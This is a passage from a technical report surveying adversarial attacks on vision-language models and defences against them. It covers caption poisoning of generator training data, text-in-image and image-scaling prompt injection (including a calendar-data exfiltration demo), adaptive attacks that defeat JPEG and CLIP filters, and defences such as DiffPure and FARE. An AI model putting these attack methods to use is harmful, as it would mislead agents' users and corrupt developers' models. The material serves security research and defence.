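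The damage grew quickly with the number of mislabelled pictures per concept:

| Mislabelled pictures per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures without the requested concept | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

With 25 concepts, 125 pictures per concept make 3,125 false pairs, a quarter of the fine-tuning set. Even the column for 25 pictures corresponds to 5% of the set. The same number of images would be a much smaller share of a fine-tuning set with millions of pictures. The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 false ones per concept, or 2.5% of the total. That generator failed to show the requested concept 97% of the time. This result is more realistic, although it comes from a single training run on a dataset that is fairly small by industry standards.

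These training sets contained only pictures that had already fooled the captioner. At a 91% success rate, an attacker would need to post about 137 pictures online to get 125 false captions, and more if the developer collected only some of the pictures.

### Commercial captioning services

Perturbations computed on one captioner fooled other captioners less than 1% of the time, so Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues optimised against eight open encoders at once. The new images fooled BLIP-3 in 81% of cases and LLaVA in 73%, but CogVLM, whose encoder differs more from those eight, in only 19%.

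They also tried two commercial services, which charged $1.50 (Google) and $0.60 (Microsoft) per 1,000 captions:

| Service | Captions that named the false concept | Generated pictures without the requested concept, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | 45% | 73% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% | 82% |

The paper's headline figure of over 73%, from the last column, is for the retrained generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. The captioning services produced the attacker's label for fewer than half of the altered pictures. However, an attacker can test each picture on the service first and post only those that work. The researchers did this with about five queries per picture, too few to trigger detection systems that look for thousands of similar queries.

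The commercial tests used only the four pairs of concepts that had been easiest to confuse in earlier tests, so other concepts would probably give lower rates. After the researchers reported the problem to both companies, Microsoft replied that it had no security impact. That may be true of the captioning service alone, but a developer who trains on its output would still get a damaged generator.

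The attack can also help people who don't want companies to train on their pictures. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues published the code for their attacks on open captioners and planned a separate tool for artists, called Hemlock.

### Attempts to clean the data

A developer can alter each picture before captioning it and still train on the original. The researchers tested this on the same four pairs of concepts, with CogVLM as the captioner. They then built an adaptive attack, which knows the defences and optimises against them:

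| Change before captioning | False captions, basic attack | False captions, adaptive attack | Damaged outputs, basic attack | Damaged outputs, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression appeared to be a complete defence only when the attacker left it out of the optimisation. The rounding in compression gives no useful gradient, so the adaptive attack uses a smooth approximation. The resulting perturbations also survived blur and noise fairly well, although the attack didn't optimise for either.

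A developer can instead search the finished pairs for suspicious ones. The researchers set each filter so that it would wrongly discard 5% of the good pairs. A filter for poor pictures caught only 6% of the false pairs because the pictures looked fine, and a filter for poor captions caught only 1% because the captions were fluent. A filter for pairs that were unusually hard for the generator to learn caught 45%. A filter that used CLIP to compare each caption with its picture caught all of them.

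The adaptive attack defeats that last filter too. Its loss has two terms:

loss = distance( f(JPEG(x + δ)), f(z) ) − α × sim(x + δ, caption of z)

Here x is the picture of a statue, δ the perturbation, z the picture of a cat and f the captioner's image encoder. The first term makes the compressed picture of the statue resemble a cat to the captioner. The second, weighted by α, raises the CLIP similarity between the altered picture and the caption of the cat picture. As a result, the CLIP filter catches only 6% of the poison. The same perturbation fools both the captioner and the filter, as happened with the agents' evaluators.

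This attacker knows exactly which defences the developer uses, which is a standard assumption in security research but hard to meet in practice. The attack on eight encoders didn't need that knowledge. It still mislabelled 77% of pictures after JPEG compression, and the CLIP filter removed only 13% of its false pairs. The 77% is well above the attack's success rate on the commercial services and on CogVLM, so it may cover only pictures on which the attack had worked before compression.

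Two defences that need more computation did better. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to reconstruct a clean version. It reduced the adaptive attack's rate of false captions to 1.7%, but it also made ordinary pictures match their captions less closely. Their average CLIP similarity fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and a developer with a typical cut-off of 0.2 would have to discard more than a quarter of the data. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds each.

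The other approach, which Nvidia used for its SANA generator, is to run several captioners and pick one of their captions. In the researchers' version with three captioners, a highly random choice reduced false captions to 38%, close to the one in three expected if the attack fools one captioner and each caption is equally likely to be chosen. Yet 60% of the generated pictures still lacked the requested concept. Always taking the caption with the highest CLIP similarity raised false captions to 99%, because the attacker had optimised for that score. A developer might do better to discard pictures on which the captioners disagree, though this would also remove some unusual but harmless ones.

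### Retrieval indexes and agent memory

Some systems answer questions by first looking up relevant pictures in a collection. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, describe a common design in which a captioner writes a description of every picture in advance. The system turns each description into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of the user's question:

score = sim( embedding of the question, embedding of the stored caption )

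A false caption would therefore change which questions retrieve the picture. A perturbed photo of a statue with the stored caption "cat" could appear in searches for cats and be missing from searches for statues until someone captions it again. If the system passes only the picture to the answering model, the model may recognize the statue. If the system also passes the caption, the model may rely on that text, as GPT-4V did.

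Liang and colleagues tested an attack that avoids false captions. They edited small but visible details, such as the part of an animal that a question asks about, and aimed for an ordinary caption so that searches would still return the picture. In tests of two retrieval designs with a collection of 30,000 pictures, 40% to 65% of the attacks produced the attacker's answer. Checking stored captions against pictures could expose a mislabelled statue, but it would often miss these edits because the caption is accurate but incomplete.

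An agent's memory could preserve a false caption in a similar way. Suppose the agent in the motorcycle example saves the note "blue dirt bike, $1,800, good match" without the photo that contradicts it. When the agent reads the note a week later, it might recommend the listing to its user or pass the note to another agent. This is an inference from how such notes work, not an experimental result. Storing a link to the original picture with each note would let the agent look again before it acts, although the same captioner would probably repeat its mistake.

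## How a false caption differs from instructions written in an image

"Caption poisoning" has two meanings. In research on training data, it means planting harmful image-caption pairs in a model's training set, which changes the model so that it makes mistakes on unaltered images. Here it means perturbing an image so that a working captioner writes a false description of it, which affects only that image and leaves the model unchanged.

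Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, studied the training-data kind. In one experiment, they tried to make the open model LLaVA-1.5 identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They paired photographs of Biden with captions that named him, then perturbed each photograph within a budget of 8/255 until its embedding resembled that of a Trump photograph. A person checking such a pair sees a picture of Biden with a true caption, but during fine-tuning the model learns to connect Biden's name with an embedding that normally represents Trump. In another experiment, the same method taught the model to describe junk food as healthy. Xu and colleagues report that as few as 50 such pairs can be enough alongside 3,500 clean ones.

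The two meanings overlap in adversarial mislabelling, where the captioner's false description becomes training data. In Shadowcast, the captions are true, and the harm comes from the perturbed images paired with them.

### One photograph, two attacks

Take the seller from the previous section, who has a red motorcycle and wants to attract shopping agents whose users asked for a blue one. The seller can perturb the photo until a captioner describes "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass". Alternatively, the seller can print a line of text across the top of the photo that tells shopping agents to choose this listing. Printing the line is text-in-image injection. In their simplest forms, the two attacks differ on five points:

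| | Perturbed photo | Photo with a printed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can see | A red motorcycle, perhaps with some grain | A red motorcycle and a line of text |
| What an OCR scan finds | No added words | The instruction |
| What goes wrong | The captioner misperceives the picture | The model reads the words correctly and obeys them |
| What the attacker needs | The captioner's weights, or open models similar to it | Suitable wording, often found by trial and error |
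| How exact the message can be | Exact wording with the weights, usually only the gist without them | Any wording that fits on the photo |

Printed words can also mislead a model without giving an order. If a seller prints "Colour: blue" in a corner of the image, the model may repeat the false label in its description. An OCR scan would find those words, but a filter that looks for commands would let them through.

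### Reading an instruction and obeying it

A model can read the line on the motorcycle photo and still ignore it. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by placing commands in 191 documents. They gave each document to six models, once as text and once as page images, and asked an ordinary question about it. The commands were to add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. In the system prompt, the researchers told the models not to trust the documents.

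On a subset of 90 documents, the researchers also asked three of the models to transcribe the command without carrying it out. These are the results for the commands to add a marker:

| Model | Transcribed the command from the image | Obeyed it in the image | Obeyed it in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91% | 38% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-5-nano | 52% | 0% | 82% |

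The models could often transcribe commands that they didn't follow, so misreading can't explain most of these differences. When the user's prompt permitted such operations, Gemini followed the commands to add a marker or change the format on every page image, although the pages had not changed.

Qwen followed commands in images less often than commands in text, but the size of the gap varied. Across all 191 documents, it replaced its answer with the attacker's phrase 78% of the time when the command was in an image and 99% when it was in text. With one wording, Qwen added the marker 37 percentage points less often for images than for text, but the gap shrank to 3 points when the attacker could try eight wordings.

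A false caption contains no instruction for the model to refuse, so training a model to ignore instructions in images doesn't address this attack. This is consistent with GPT-4o being less resistant to false beliefs than to changes to its goals.

Turning an image into text can make a printed instruction more dangerous. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave Qwen 89 documents as page images, as OCR transcripts and as the original text. Qwen carried out commands to add a marker or change the format in 1.1% of cases from the images, 41.8% from the transcripts and 71.0% from the original text. Commands could work even though the transcripts contained recognition errors. If a captioner copies the line on the motorcycle photo into its description, the agent's main model will also receive that line as text. The experiment covers only one fairly small model, but it is a reason not to treat OCR output as safer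 than the image it came from.

### Disturbing an answer and choosing its words

A perturbation can change a model's answer without delivering the attacker's message. Liu and Lao measured the two outcomes separately in VisInject. They chose seven phrases, including a web address, a request for the user's card number and an order to ignore earlier instructions. For each phrase, they computed a strange-looking image that pushed a group of two to four open models towards producing the phrase, whatever the question. They then hid each image in seven ordinary photographs and screenshots using AnyAttack, a network that turns one picture into faint noise that can be added to another.

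The researchers asked each model 15 harmless questions about the clean and altered pictures, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers. A pair counted as disturbed if the similarity ratio between the two answers, the same measure that Sun and colleagues use for transcriptions, fell below 0.85. A language-model judge looked for the chosen phrase or anything related to it. One of the four models, BLIP-2, accounted for a third of the pairs and showed no change in any of them, so the second column leaves it out:

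| Outcome | All 6,615 pairs | The 4,410 pairs without BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer disturbed | 66.4% | 99.5% |
| Any trace of the message | 0.756% (50 pairs) | 1.1% |
| Message word for word | 0.030% (2 pairs) | 0.05% |

The order to ignore earlier instructions left no trace in any of its 945 pairs. Both exact deliveries contained the web address and came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the published example, the researchers asked the model to extract the text from a screenshot of Python code, but it described a web browser and included the attacker's address.

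The attack disturbed the output far more often than it delivered the target under any reasonable count, but the criteria for both are loose. A pair counted as disturbed if its similarity ratio fell below 0.85, which can result from a change of wording. Every pair for Qwen2-VL-2B met that criterion, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56%. Any trace of the target counted as at least partial delivery. When the target was the request for a card number, for example, an invented account number on a bill counted. The main results include no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so some of the 50 traces might have appeared without the attack.

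The evidence is also narrower than the number of pairs makes it look, because all 6,615 come from seven pictures, seven phrases and four small models. The 50 traces were about as common on photographs as on screenshots and documents. The three photographs produced 21, an average of 7 each, and the four screenshots and documents produced 29, an average of about 7, though a scanned bill had the most and a chat screenshot had none. Liu and Lao say that the traces cluster on screenshots and documents, where text such as an address already fits, but this is true of the clearest deliveries and not of the full set.

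BLIP-2's score of zero is also puzzling, because the attack used BLIP-2 when computing the original images. Liu and Lao suggest three possible causes: AnyAttack may remove the part of the signal that affects BLIP-2, shrinking the picture may smooth the noise away, or the other models may have dominated the optimisation. An error in the test software is a fourth possibility. Liu and Lao did not test BLIP-2 on the original image without the AnyAttack step, which would help separate these causes.

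The paper describes calibrating its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against a "human labeller", but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7. When looking for the message, the two models had an agreement score of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that two language models mostly agreed, but it doesn't show whether people would have reached the same verdicts. The only test on a commercial model was a single manual upload to GPT-4o, which detected distortion and read the code correctly. The researchers did not keep the transcript.

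VisInject's most important limitation is its AnyAttack step, which converts the signal into noise without checking whether the target model still produces the phrase. Liu and Lao themselves think this step erases much of the message. AnyAttack also did poorly in Nie and colleagues' tests on commercial models, whereas perturbations optimised directly against an open model, such as Schlarmann and Hein's, can deliver a complete message. VisInject therefore gives good reason to count disturbance and delivery separately, but its 0.030% figure comes from one indirect method and is weak evidence of what perturbations can do in general.

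### Exact messages without access to the model

The difference in exactness is much clearer when the attacker can't inspect the model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) compared perturbations with readable text as attacks on commercial models. They used 100 document images, each with an ordinary question from the user. In one test, the attacker had to make the model call a particular software tool that the user hadn't asked for, and any error in the tool's name or arguments counted as a failure.

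The researchers tried three perturbation attacks computed on open models. They also printed a line at the top of the image that dictated the beginning of the model's answer. If the first wording failed, another language model rewrote it and tried again:

| Model | Perturbations from open models | Readable text, first wording | Readable text, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 47% |
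| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% to 10% | 32% | 85% |

Two of the three perturbation attacks failed in every case. A stricter requirement that the image look normal can't explain this, because the researchers set no limit on how much the pixels could change. Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest that small differences in how models process text and follow instructions are enough to break a long, exact output. The competing methods they tested did not include O-Attack, but it would probably do little better at producing a tool call, because it controls the subject of a description rather than its wording.

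For the motorcycle seller, this means a perturbation could plausibly make a closed model misidentify the vehicle, but would be a poor way to make it submit a particular order form. The printed line could be used to attempt either.

An attacker who prints text in an image doesn't need gradients, but does need to search for wording that works. The search allowed up to 1,600 queries per image, whereas O-Attack needs no queries to the target model. Wordings developed on Claude Opus 4.7 also succeeded in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without further search. The two attackers need different resources, and it isn't obvious that either needs less.

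### What a text scan can find

Chen, Tsai and colleagues also tried to stop their own attack with OCR. GPT-5-mini transcribed each image, and the main model received the transcript together with the image and the user's question. The table gives the share of tool-call attacks that still succeeded:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
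| Transcript with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same transcript, with a warning to ignore instructions that appear only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript, with warnings before and after it | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Removing the instruction from the transcript had little effect on GPT-5.5, probably because the model could still read it in the image. The warnings seem to account for much of the reduction. A system prompt that told the models to treat text in images as data reduced the rates to 36%, 11% and 14% without any OCR.

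These figures overstate how well the defences work because the attacker developed the text against undefended models and never adapted it to the defences. With 100 tasks per model, chance could move a rate near 50% by about 10 points. The published results don't give the models' accuracy on ordinary questions under each defence, so any loss of accuracy for honest users is unknown.

Differences in setup may explain why the full transcript succeeded as a defence for the commercial models, while Qwen obeyed OCR text far more often than images. Qwen received the transcript instead of the image, whereas the commercial models received both, with warnings placed directly around the transcript. The attack text in the commercial tests was also tailored to a setting without any transcript. The two experiments suggest that transcription alone is not a defence, and that the instructions surrounding the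 transcript matter.

None of this helps with the perturbed motorcycle photo. OCR might return the number plate or nothing, and either result would be correct. To find the attack, a scanner has to look for unusual pixels or compare the picture with its description.

Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, instruct a general-purpose VLM to examine the image for unnatural noise, then read the text, then check whether the two fit together. They report detecting up to 99.8% of 500 web pages with perturbations designed to hijack agents, a type of attack that models had consistently missed in an earlier benchmark. But the prompt describes what to look for in some detail, including greenish and purple tints, so the detector may work less well on noise that looks different. The ordinary images added to measure false alarms were mostly photographs of yoga poses, which are a poor substitute for the compressed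 screenshots and product photos that a web agent processes.

### Perturbations that carry commands

The distinction is harder to draw when a false caption contains an order, as in some of Wu, Shah and colleagues' attacks on shopping agents. The captioner made the first error by producing the order from a photo that contained no such words. When the attack succeeded, the agent's main model read the caption correctly but made a second error by obeying it.

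An input filter that runs OCR on the photo would find nothing, but one that scans the caption could find the command. The caption filter would let through "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass", because that sentence is suspicious only to someone who has seen the motorcycle.

A second hybrid splits the message between pixels and text. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, start with a command and generate a picture that illustrates it. If the command is to polish some writing, the picture might show a person polishing his words in an empty room. They then perturb an ordinary image until its embedding resembles the generated picture's.

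The researchers acknowledge that this step alone "may not guarantee precise control" over what the agent does, so their attack also adds written commands to the user's prompt and to documents the agent retrieves. The text adds details to the gist conveyed by the perturbation, as the separate experiments would predict. A text filter could still inspect the written part, although the researchers report that the defences they tested were largely ineffective.

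### Text that people can't see

An attacker can also make printed instructions hard for people to read, most simply by using small or faint text. In Chen, Tsai and colleagues' tests, text in almost the same colour as the page still produced the attacker's chosen tool call in 77% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in none on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Text 8 pixels high produced it in 76% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers didn't test whether people noticed the text, and someone who zoomed in might well find it.

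Image scaling can hide text more thoroughly. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show an instruction after software shrinks them for the model. Shrinking combines several original pixels into one, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows how the software does this can arrange the original pixels so that words appear only in the smaller copy. Resizing can also erase a perturbation, as in the earlier chequerboard example.

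The security company demonstrated the method on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, its command-line tool and Google Assistant, and on the agent service Genspark. In the main demonstration, the command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to the attacker. It was configured to approve tool calls without asking the user. In Vertex AI Studio, the interface showed the original image while the model received a smaller version, which would mislead even a careful user.

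The altered pixels resemble a perturbation, but the model correctly reads words that are present in the image it receives. The attacker needs to know the resizing method but not the model's weights. A person or an OCR program could read the same words in the downscaled copy. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling where possible, and otherwise showing users the exact image the model receives. It also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

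Research at Cisco comes closer to removing the distinction. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) examine how the appearance of text in an image affects whether a model follows it. On Cisco's website, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues describe this work, which tested four models with 1,000 harmful requests. The success rate of the attacks rose quickly as the letters grew from 6 to 10 pixels and then levelled off, which suggests that the models could not reliably read smaller text. Heavy blur reduced the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 16.4% to 0.7%.

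The second part of Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* reports an attempt to reverse this effect. The researchers perturbed images whose text was too small, blurred or rotated to work, increasing each image's similarity to the original words in several open embedding models. The success rate rose from 0% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on heavily blurred text, and from 0% to 16% for GPT-4o on rotated text.

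The failures show that a model can read an instruction without obeying it. With 6-pixel text, the perturbation reduced the number of images that GPT-4o couldn't read from 35 to 10 out of 50, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. In other conditions, refusals also fell, so the perturbation may sometimes affect more than legibility.

These results don't yet establish that a model can follow instructions that neither people nor OCR programs can read. Cisco selected 50 requests that had worked on GPT-4o and Claude as plain text but failed on both as degraded images, so the rates don't apply to requests in general. The account also reports no tests with human readers or an OCR program, although it argues that both would struggle with the altered images. In *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* (Underhill, 2026), Cisco's Amy Chang calls the changes "imperceptible".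 But if the 12.5% limit applies to each pixel value, it is about 32/255, twice O-Attack's budget. A viewer would probably notice the noise, even if the blurred words stayed illegible.

### Consequences for filters and for trust in captions

Visibility is a poor way to tell the attacks apart. Written instructions may be too faint to notice, and a perturbation at 16/255 may be easy to spot. The attacker's knowledge of the model is also only a rough guide, since both attacks can work on closed models.

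Two differences hold up better. First, for an attacker without access to the model's weights, readable text is still much better than a perturbation at producing exact wording, and the hybrid attack that needed precise control added text to get it. Second, misperceiving an image is still different from obeying it, if each component is considered separately. For example, a captioner can misperceive a photo and write a command, which another model then obeys. Cisco's perturbations are the hardest case for this distinction because they may affect both reading and refusal within one model.

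An OCR scan should examine the resized image that the model receives, since the original may not contain the words. A system that uses captions or transcripts should scan those as well, because a command may first appear there. Even then, a text scan only catches messages that look wrong as text, so it can't check whether a caption that describes a motorcycle as blue is true.

Permission checks have a similar limit. A rule against text in an image triggering a purchase could stop the printed instruction, because the user never asked for that purchase. It would not stop the false caption if the user had asked the agent to buy a blue motorcycle, because the order would appear correct.

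A developer should therefore trust a caption no more than the image it describes. Even if the developer's own software generated the caption, the seller chose the pixels and may have indirectly chosen the words. In the motorcycle listing, the agent should treat "blue" in the caption the same way as "blue" in the seller's title, as a claim about the product that it has not yet checked.

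## Trials of defences

Researchers have tried cleaning the image before the model receives it, training the image encoder to resist perturbations, and using a second system to check the output text. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker could plan for the defence.

### Adaptive attacks

Suppose a defence D processes each image before the model f receives it. An attacker who doesn't know about D looks for a perturbation δ that minimises the loss L( f(x + δ) ). An attacker who knows about D can use an adaptive attack, which minimises L( f(D(x + δ)) ) instead.

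In the earlier chequerboard example, if D halves the image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, the changes of +8, −8, −8 and +8 cancel. An attacker who expects the averaging can instead change all four pixels by +8, which stays within the same budget and leaves the full change in the smaller image.

Randomness and rounding make it harder, but not impossible, to adapt an attack to a defence. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. If it rounds values, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of the rounding, as Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues did to defeat JPEG compression.

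A trial that uses fixed images, perturbed to fool the undefended model, is most informative when the defence fails, because an attacker who adapts to the defence should do at least as well. If the defence succeeds, the trial shows only that it stops attackers who haven't planned for it.

Testing only with a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) attacked an undefended LLaVA model with full access and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its captions had a CIDEr score of 116 on clean photographs and 94 after the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The score fell to 13 after 100 steps of PGD and to 6 after 100 steps of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size.

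### Cleaning the image

Compression and simple filters take little computation and work with any model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports a trial of eight settings on 50 images made with its own attack, VISTA, which did not take the defences into account. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value among its neighbours, while an averaging filter uses their mean. The table gives the attack's success rate:

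| Processing before the model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90% | 96% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 94% | 90% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 92% | 92% |
| Resizing to 512 pixels | 92% | 96% |
| Resizing to 768 pixels | 90% | 94% |
| Random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging filter | 62% | 56% |

JPEG compression and resizing each changed the result by at most three images compared with no processing. Resizing was unlikely to work here because the attack images were 224 pixels wide and the software apparently enlarged them, which doesn't average out changes to neighbouring pixels. Shrinking an image can average them out, and it greatly weakened Han and colleagues' attack on large pages.

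VISTA's perturbations don't seem to depend on the fine patterns that JPEG discards. In one amplified example, the changes form broad patches that follow a butterfly's wings and the petals around it, and many are close to the limit of 16 levels.

Noise and smoothing stopped more attacks, but over half still worked. Some of the failed attacks may also have produced a wrong caption, since the success rate counts only captions that resemble the target. The trial doesn't show how the filters affect captions of clean images. They could cause serious reading errors in clean documents, because a filter strong enough to weaken a perturbation also blurs thin strokes, and a small 8 may then look like a 6.

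DiffPure uses diffusion purification, which is meant to avoid this blurring. The diffusion model fills in detail lost to the added noise, using patterns learned from its training images.

This defence depends mostly on the reconstruction. In the linear example from the first section, a perturbation of 1/255 moved the score by 5.9. Random noise ten times as strong would typically move it by only another 0.15 in either direction, so the attack would still succeed. Adding more noise before the reconstruction erases more of the perturbation, but also more of the picture. On an invoice, the diffusion model might then redraw a faint 1 as a 7, even if nobody had tampered with the image.

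DiffPure stopped nearly all false captions in the trials on training data, but the attacker's loss in that test included only JPEG compression and a CLIP filter, not DiffPure itself. An attack on DiffPure would need gradients through its whole reconstruction of the image, averaged over many random draws. This would take a lot of computation, but a determined attacker could do it.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

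Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. For an image encoder with weights φ, the developer looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ max L(φ, z, yᵢ), where z can be any image within ε of xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a training picture and yᵢ its label. The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation within the budget, which developers approximate with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed picture. Training alternates between the two, so each attack targets the encoder's current weights.

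TeCoA, an early defence for CLIP, trains the encoder to match each attacked ImageNet photograph with the name of its class. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this. The training uses only ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. If training changes an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine similarity is still 1, but a VLM that uses the raw embedding receives numbers twice as large as those it learned to interpret.

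Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder, the loss for a picture x is

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², where z can be any image within ε of x

This loss pulls the embedding of the attacked picture towards the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. In the example above, the squared distance is 25, so the loss penalises the change in length. Clean pictures also keep roughly their old embeddings, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

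The researchers tested the encoders in LLaVA-1.5. They used CIDEr to score captions of MSCOCO photographs, and accuracy to score answers to TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The budget in the first column is the one used in training.

| Encoder | Captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | TextVQA: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
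| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 24.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |

These trials gave the attacker full access to the defended model, so they are much better evidence of how well a defence works than trials on fixed images. The researchers first ran the attacks that needed less computation, then ran the more demanding ones only on the images where those had failed.

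FARE clearly helps, but it doesn't restore normal performance. With training at 4/255, the caption score under the stronger attack rose from 3.1 to 40.9, about a third of the original encoder's score on clean pictures. On clean images, the training reduced caption scores by 11% and TextVQA accuracy by 26%. Reading text probably depends more on fine detail, which this training makes the encoder less sensitive to. In OpenFlamingo with the same encoder, TextVQA accuracy was only 2.9% under attack at 4/255, compared with 18.6% on clean pictures.

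The claim in the paper's abstract that stealthy attacks on users are "no longer possible" with the robust encoder holds only in a narrow sense. In one targeted attack at 4/255, LLaVA with the original encoder output an invitation to visit a web address instead of a description of a busy street, while LLaVA with FARE still described the street. But the table shows that an attacker who wants any wrong caption can still make captions much worse. The caption tests also went no higher than 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 used in O-Attack and VISTA.

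Later work has mostly added more training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model from scratch on attacked web images, then used attacked images again while teaching LLaVA to follow instructions. Their paper, *Double Visual Defense*, reports that this made captioning about 30% more robust than earlier methods, and visual question answering about 20%. If the captioning gain is relative to FARE's score of 40.9, the new score would be about 53; if it is in points, about 71. Both are well below the 115.5 that an ordinary encoder scores on clean images. Few developers could afford to train an encoder from scratch.

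*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) instead uses text to guide the fine-tuning, to make CLIP's classifications more robust. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts several robust encoders into LLaVA and also trains the language model on attacked images. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still calls FARE's overall robustness limited, particularly against newer attacks. That paper promotes a competing method, but the scores above support its judgement.

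Low resolution also makes text harder for models to read. FARE was fine-tuned on images of 224 by 224 pixels. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues raised the resolution of another encoder, SigLIP, from 224 to 384 pixels, its TextVQA score on clean images rose from 38.8 to 55.1. Under an attack at 8/255, the score rose only from 5.3 to 6.7. A larger language model did not help either. Under the same attack, LLaVA's caption score was 12.5 with 7 billion parameters and 7.0 with 13 billion.

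### Comparing two readers

A developer can give the same image to two models and reject it if their outputs disagree. Suppose that an attack fools each model 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools both on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of images. If the models always fail on the same images, it fools both on 40%, and the comparison catches nothing. For a correlation ρ between their errors, the share is

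0.4² + ρ × 0.4 × 0.6

| Correlation | Both wrong | One wrong | Neither wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The second column is the worst case for missed attacks, because two models can fail in different ways. Different failures are less likely under a targeted attack, which pushes both models towards the same false description.

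Developers have little reason to assume that different models will fail independently, because attacks such as O-Attack look for perturbations that transfer to many models at once. Nie and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a butterfly towards a scene of a person asleep among cats, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini and Grok all described the sleeper and the cats. Those captions agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the attack.

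An attack can fool two models on many of the same images even if its successes on them are uncorrelated. O-Attack succeeded on 77.2% of images with GPT-5.4 and 81.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If both rates cover the same images, the attack must have fooled both models on at least 77.2 + 81.6 − 100 = 58.8% of them. If its successes on the two models were independent, it would have fooled both on 63%.

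Testing with only one attack can also make a pair of models look safer than it is. In the VISTA study, M-Attack succeeded on 96% of images against GPT-5 but only 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it succeeded against both on at most 9%. VISTA-Proxy succeeded on 93% and 64%, so it succeeded against both on at least 57%.

A VLM with two encoders can be misled by an attack on just one of them, so the second encoder doesn't act as a cross-check. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested VLMs that receive embeddings from two encoders. They attacked only the picture that went to one of them, DINOv2, and gave the other encoder the clean picture. The caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 when the second encoder was CLIP, and from 125.9 to 25.2 when it was SigLIP. GPT-4V was similarly misled when it had both the screenshot and a false caption.

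A useful comparison therefore needs separate outputs and a rule for disagreements. The rule should compare facts, such as a colour or a total, because two accurate captions rarely use the same words. In the sleeping-person example, some models counted two cats and others three. But models also miscount in clean pictures, so a strict rule would reject many clean pictures too.

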